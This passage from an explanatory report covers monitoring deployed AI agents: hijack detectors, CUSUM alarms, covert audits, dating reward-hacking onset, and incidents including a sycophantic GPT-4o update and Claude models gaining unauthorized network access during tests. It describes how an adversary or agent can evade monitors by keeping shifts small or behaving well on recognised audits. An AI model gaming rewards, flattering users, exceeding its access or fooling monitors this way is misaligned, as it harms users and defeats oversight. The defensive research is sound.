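*AgentDrift* and *DriftNet* study agents hijacked by such hidden instructions. In *AgentDrift* (2026), a simple classifier that looked for suspicious words and outside recipients caught 88.0 per cent of full hijacks. It caught only 8.2 per cent of partial hijacks and 23.1 per cent of delayed ones, where a few bad actions occur within an otherwise normal task. It also flagged 18.7 per cent of cases where the agent resisted the attack, nearly twice its rate for harmless cases, because the attacker's text was still present. *DriftNet* (2026) found the same weaknesses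 in this kind of classifier. Its own detector, which compares the agent's behaviour with the task, caught more attacks and raised fewer of these false alarms.

### Weighing the defences

Running a fixed and an adaptive baseline together offsets some of the weaknesses of each. If only the adaptive baseline raises an alarm, something has changed suddenly but remains within the old limits. If only the fixed one does, the system has changed slowly, through either learning or sabotage, and the company has to audit tickets to find out which. It should update the fixed baseline only after those audits find no sabotage. The pair produces more false alarms than either baseline alone, and an adversary can still choose a shift small enough to delay the fixed baseline's alarm.

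*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) shows how a fixed baseline can miss a gradual change. Hong slowly corrupted the velocity readings of four simulated robots. Detectors monitored the errors of a model that predicted each robot's next state, using a baseline from before the corruption began. They almost always raised an alarm before the episode ended if the rate of corruption was above a certain threshold, and almost never did if it was below. This threshold varied with the robot and the detector, so designers have to measure it for each system.

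*Sealed reference tests* give the agent a fixed set of tickets whose correct answers the company already knows. The company keeps the set away from customers, the agent's memory and anyone who could tamper with it. The set serves the same purpose for the agent as Li's anchor sets do for a judge. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends something similar for inputs, a trusted "golden" reference distribution taken from training data or a curated validation set. Sealed tests can reveal a poisoned memory or an altered model, however slowly the change happened, but like Kaplan's fixed questions, they can't reveal a change in the world.

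Audits can reveal such a change, but only if the opponent can't tell which tickets the company will audit. If the opponent recognizes half of the audited tickets and behaves well on those, the audits show only half of the true rise in failures, and the worst-case damage doubles. The company should choose tickets at random after they close, and the auditor's contact with the customer should look like ordinary follow-up. Random selection takes almost no effort, so it is probably the first defence to adopt. *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (2026) studies this problem formally, with a defender who must probe a system for changes without an adversary noticing.

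Caps on the harm an agent can do per step limit losses even when detection fails. Suppose the agent can grant at most $500 a day in refunds without a person's approval. If an attack leaves the monitored stream unchanged, the next alarm will come only by chance, after an average of 500 days when γ is 10,000 audits, so the average loss is at most $250,000. A thorough inspection every 100 days would cap the loss at $50,000 if it finds the attack. The drawback is that people must also approve legitimate refunds above the limit.

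Such limits matter most when harm occurs before the detector has enough data. One of Hong's robots, a one-legged hopper, fell on average 25 steps after a moderate corruption began, but the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Adjusting the alarm threshold would not have supplied the missing data. The hopper was already unstable, however, and fell in about half of the runs with almost no corruption.

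The company also needs to know how its whole set of defences performs against the worst shift, because an average over convenient test cases will not show this. It can simulate shifts of different sizes and speeds, record the total harm before each alarm, and judge the monitor by the largest total. A CUSUM built on a least favourable pair handles the smallest break the company has decided to detect, but an opponent can keep shifts below that size, so the tests should include smaller ones too. They should also include disturbances that come and go, because all of Hong's detectors missed a corruption that oscillated around zero. Tests with planted inputs should include partial and delayed hijacks at realistic frequencies. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) lists earlier evaluations in which attacks made up about 39 or 50 per cent of the test cases,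 far more than a support company would expect among its tickets.

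## Testing the monitor and acting on its alarms

At one break in 10,000 audits, the support company would see a real proxy break about once every 500 days. It can't wait that long to find out whether its monitor works, so its testers must create breaks on purpose in a copy of the system that no customer uses.

### Injecting breaks of known size

Testers could run a copy of the agent on past tickets with simulated customers and, from a chosen ticket onwards, change the product so that some of the usual advice fails. If the monitor reads only audits, they can test it with less work by changing the recorded outcomes of old tickets. Testing a monitor that reads messages, actions or activations requires running the agent on the altered tickets.

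The breaks should differ in size, for example raising the unsolved share to 5.7, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. Some should be sudden and others spread over several weeks, and some should follow a long quiet period. The testers also need control runs, some with no change and some with a harmless one, such as an increase in Spanish messages that the agent handles equally well. If the monitor raises as many alarms in the runs with harmless changes as in the broken ones, it is detecting change in general rather than harm.

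A hidden change is a useful check on the test itself. A monitor that reads only customers' first messages has no information about such a change, so if it appears to detect one, a flaw in the test is revealing which tickets were altered. For example, the altered tickets might all have later dates.

The testers should set the threshold, the baseline and the rule for counting a detection before they look at the validation runs. They need fresh runs if they adjust any of these later. They also need fresh runs for each new model, because Şenol's alarm rule missed most changes on models it was not developed on. An alarm before the break counts as false. The testers should report the detection delay as well as the AUROC, because the detector with the best AUROC in OOD-RL-Bench was the slowest.

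The number of runs limits what a test can establish. If the monitor catches all 20 injected breaks, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent takes 59 detections without a miss. Measuring the mean time to false alarm takes far more data. To measure it to within about 20 per cent, testers need around 100 false alarms, which means a million audits when γ = 10,000. At 20 audits a day that would take 137 years, so testers have to resample old audits instead.

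### Breaks the monitor misses

Suppose testers inject three breaks and follow each one for 500 audits. They compare the two CUSUMs from earlier, one built for a rise to 20 per cent and one for a rise to 10 per cent. For simplicity, each takes exactly its average delay to raise an alarm.

| Result | Built for 20 per cent | Built for 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Delay after a rise to 10 per cent | Missed | 340 |
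| Delay after a rise to 20 per cent | 63 | 82 |
| Delay after a rise to 50 per cent | 16 | 25 |
| Average delay, leaving out the miss | 40 | 149 |
| Average delay, counting the miss as 500 | 193 | 149 |
| Extra unsolved problems by the alarm or the end of the test | 2,080 | 2,030 |

The CUSUM built for 20 per cent is slower on average than the other, but leaving out the miss makes it look almost four times as fast. Counting the miss as 500 audits still understates the delay, because the break was still doing harm when the test ended. That CUSUM needs about 680 audits to detect the small break, which would bring its average delay to 253 audits and the harm to about 2,530 problems.

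Harm within the test period is nearly the same for both because the CUSUM built for 20 per cent is quicker to detect the breaks that do the most damage per day. A single average would obscure these differences, so testers should report misses, delay and harm separately for each size of break.

### Dating a break that has no sharp onset

Measuring a delay requires a starting date, which is hard to determine when the proxy and the goal drift apart gradually. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) developed a way to date such a drift in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their data come from training, where the model was learning to exploit a flawed reward, whereas the deployed support agent stays the same while the product changes.

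A judge model scored each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric. Wang and colleagues added a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had a feature they had chosen, such as praise for itself. The score without the bonus, the clean score, served as their measure of true quality. They placed the onset at the first training step where two conditions held together:

- The average gap between the rewarded score and the clean score had reached a threshold of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12.
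- Among the answers with the highest rewarded scores, the share that used the shortcut had reached 15, 20, 25 or 30 per cent.

They smoothed both measures over five steps and tried all 12 combinations of thresholds. They used the most common result as the reference onset, and the earliest and latest results as its range.

This definition marks when the shortcut spreads, and the harm may start later. The gap is 0.5 times the share of answers that earned the bonus, so a gap of 0.10 means one answer in five earned it. Neither condition requires the clean score to fall, although in these runs it did fall or level off once the shortcut had spread.

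Five of the researchers then labelled 120 answers from four of the runs, drawn from before, around and after the onset. They didn't see the training step or the reward, and rated the shortcut as absent, weak or dominant. Any two gave the same label 85 per cent of the time, and at least three of the five agreed on every answer. People can therefore recognize the shortcuts consistently, but the researchers did not date the onset in this audit, so it does not independently confirm the dates.

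The experiment covered four kinds of bias on two datasets, one of health questions and one of instruction-following tasks. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations. The table gives the training step at which exploitation began and the estimates from three detectors.

| Dataset and rewarded feature | Reference onset (range) | RHDA-Plus | Claude Code with Opus | Reasoning monitor |
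|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, reassuring closings | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | No alarm |
| Health, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | No alarm |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| Instructions, three-part format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | No alarm |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |

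Self-praise took longest to appear. In the first 60 steps it occurred mostly in poor answers, so training for quality did little to reinforce it. The features that appeared early were about as common in good answers as in bad ones. This explanation fits all six runs reasonably well, but six runs is a small sample.

RHDA-Plus is a language-model agent that reads the log of prompts, answers and rewarded scores, runs its own analyses and compares training steps until it has narrowed down the onset. Claude Code, a general coding agent, received the same log. The reasoning monitor read three examples of the model's written reasoning and answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. None of the three saw the clean score.

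RHDA-Plus had the smallest total error of any detector, at 120 steps. The reasoning monitor's total of 217 is lower than the 274 for Claude Code with Opus, but only because it leaves out the three runs where the monitor raised no alarm. The monitor's average error in the runs it flagged was 72 steps, compared with 46 for Claude Code with Opus over all six runs. Wang and colleagues report the misses alongside the totals, so readers can easily spot the problem.

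These errors are not detection delays, because every detector worked on a finished log and could use later steps to date the onset, and because a date that was too early counted the same as one that was too late. The comparison also gives no false-alarm rate, because it leaves out the two combinations in which the model never exploited the bias, which would have been natural controls.

For the support agent, testers could apply the same method to the gap between the share of tickets closed and the share solved, and to the share of tickets that close because the customer has stopped replying. They should then measure the delay from both ends of the range. In the three-part format run, RHDA-Plus was 82 steps late when measured from the reference onset but still within the range, so whether it made an error depends on the date chosen.

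### A flattering model and three server faults

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it was *sycophantic*. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the test results before launch generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response.

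OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI does not say which signal made this clear. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore detected the problem about three days after the rollout began and had fully restored the previous version after about five.

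The update changed the agent by training it on a worse reward, so strictly speaking this was not goal misgeneralization. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025) on 30 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

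But user approval was also one of OpenAI's measures of quality, and that measure did stop tracking the goal. A CUSUM set to detect a fall in approval would probably have stayed near zero. OpenAI knew when the model had changed, so a direct comparison of the two versions, like Kaplan's, with questions about sycophancy, would have been more useful than a sequential alarm. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before launches.

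Anthropic took longer to find the faults it described in a postmortem in September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that three bugs in the systems that run Claude had lowered the quality of some answers. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. Another corrupted the output, and the third, a compiler bug, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

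Users noticed that answers were getting worse, but the problem at first looked like normal variation. The bugs had different symptoms and occurred at different rates on different hardware, so the complaints pointed to no single cause. The longest-running problem lasted from 5 August to 4 September, according to a status notice that Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September. Anthropic reported on 12 September in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the root causes. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. The company promised more sensitive evaluations in more places, which suggests that results from the existing ones had stayed close to normal.

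This was a loss of capability rather than a proxy break, because the servers were faulty and the models' aims had not changed. Audits of outcomes could still detect it, and monitoring each group of servers separately would help, as it did with billing tickets. If the failure rate rises from 5 to 20 per cent on servers that handle 16 per cent of requests, a CUSUM for those servers alone detects the fault in about a quarter of the time that one for all requests takes.

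### What outsiders could verify

Both of those accounts come from the companies themselves. METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI systems, has examined Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, and has an appendix on how the company monitors its internal use of them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing.

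Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They reviewed a document and had no access to the monitor, so they could not inject test cases to measure its miss rate or delay.

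More access does not always lead to more disclosure. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about the pace of research rather than monitoring, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Detection can take months, as one incident in testing rather than deployment shows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. This resembles a hidden change, since the instructions described a harmless exercise and only the consequences differed. Anthropic reported three of the cases in July 2026 after scanning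 about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi cites the earlier cases as a reason to doubt that the company's monitoring would notice a misaligned model.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Those four test the search as injected breaks would, but a search that finds all four could still have a miss rate as high as 53 per cent.

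A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers. The support company can guard against this by sending a known failure through the whole monitoring process every week and checking that the CUSUM registers it. Staff should then remove that result from the sum so that the test does not push it towards a false alarm.

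### Responding to an alarm

When an alarm sounds, the company can audit more tickets, restrict what the agent may do, switch to a *fallback policy* (another way of handling the work) or shut the agent down. OpenAI took two of these steps when it changed the model's instructions and then restored the previous version. The support company has to fall back on human staff, because every version of its agent learned its advice before the product changed and restoring an old one would not help.

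A cost comparison can guide the choice. Suppose that:

- A real break leaves 150 more problems unsolved each day, at a cost of $20 each, and 120 of them are in billing.
- Staff can take over the 200 billing tickets a day, or all 1,000 tickets, for an extra $4 per ticket, and they solve as many as the agent did before the break.
- The company can do 200 extra audits in one day at $5 each. They should find about 10 unsolved tickets if nothing has changed and 40 if the break is real, which is enough to settle the question.
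- An inquiry into the cause costs $3,000, and the problem is fixed, or the alarm dismissed, five days after it sounds. With extra audits, the company can dismiss a false alarm after one day and skip the inquiry.

| Response | Cost if the break is real | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Start an inquiry and change nothing else | $18,000 | $3,000 |
| Audit for a day, then give billing to staff if the break is confirmed | $12,600 | $1,000 |
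| Give billing to staff at once and audit for a day | $11,000 | $1,800 |
| Give billing to staff for five days without extra audits | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| Give all tickets to staff for five days | $23,000 | $23,000 |

Acting immediately is better than auditing first if the alarm has more than a one-in-three chance of being real. With γ at 10,000 audits and one break in 10,000, about half of the alarms are real, so the company should hand over billing immediately and audit at the same time. In the fleet considered earlier, only one alarm in eleven was real, so auditing first is better there.

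Handing over every ticket is too expensive in this example, but it could be worthwhile if unsolved problems cost more. At $200 each, leaving the other tickets with the agent for the first day would cost $6,000 in a real break, while moving them to staff would cost $3,200. Moving every ticket at once would then be cheaper if the chance of a real break were above about 53 per cent.

Shutting the agent down without a replacement would leave 1,000 customers a day waiting. A shutdown still makes sense when the harm may be irreversible and the company cannot restrict the agent quickly enough to prevent it. The company should decide in advance who may order a shutdown and on what evidence, since a dispute over the alarm would delay the shutdown.

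Once staff take over billing, audits of the agent's remaining tickets no longer show how good its billing advice is. To find out when the agent can safely take billing back, the company can let it keep drafting billing replies for staff to check before sending.

The CUSUM can also help the company find the customers already affected. The company can estimate when the break began by finding the last time the sum was at zero before the alarm. If that was 66 audits earlier, about 3,300 tickets have closed since, and around 660 of the customers who filed them still have an unsolved problem.
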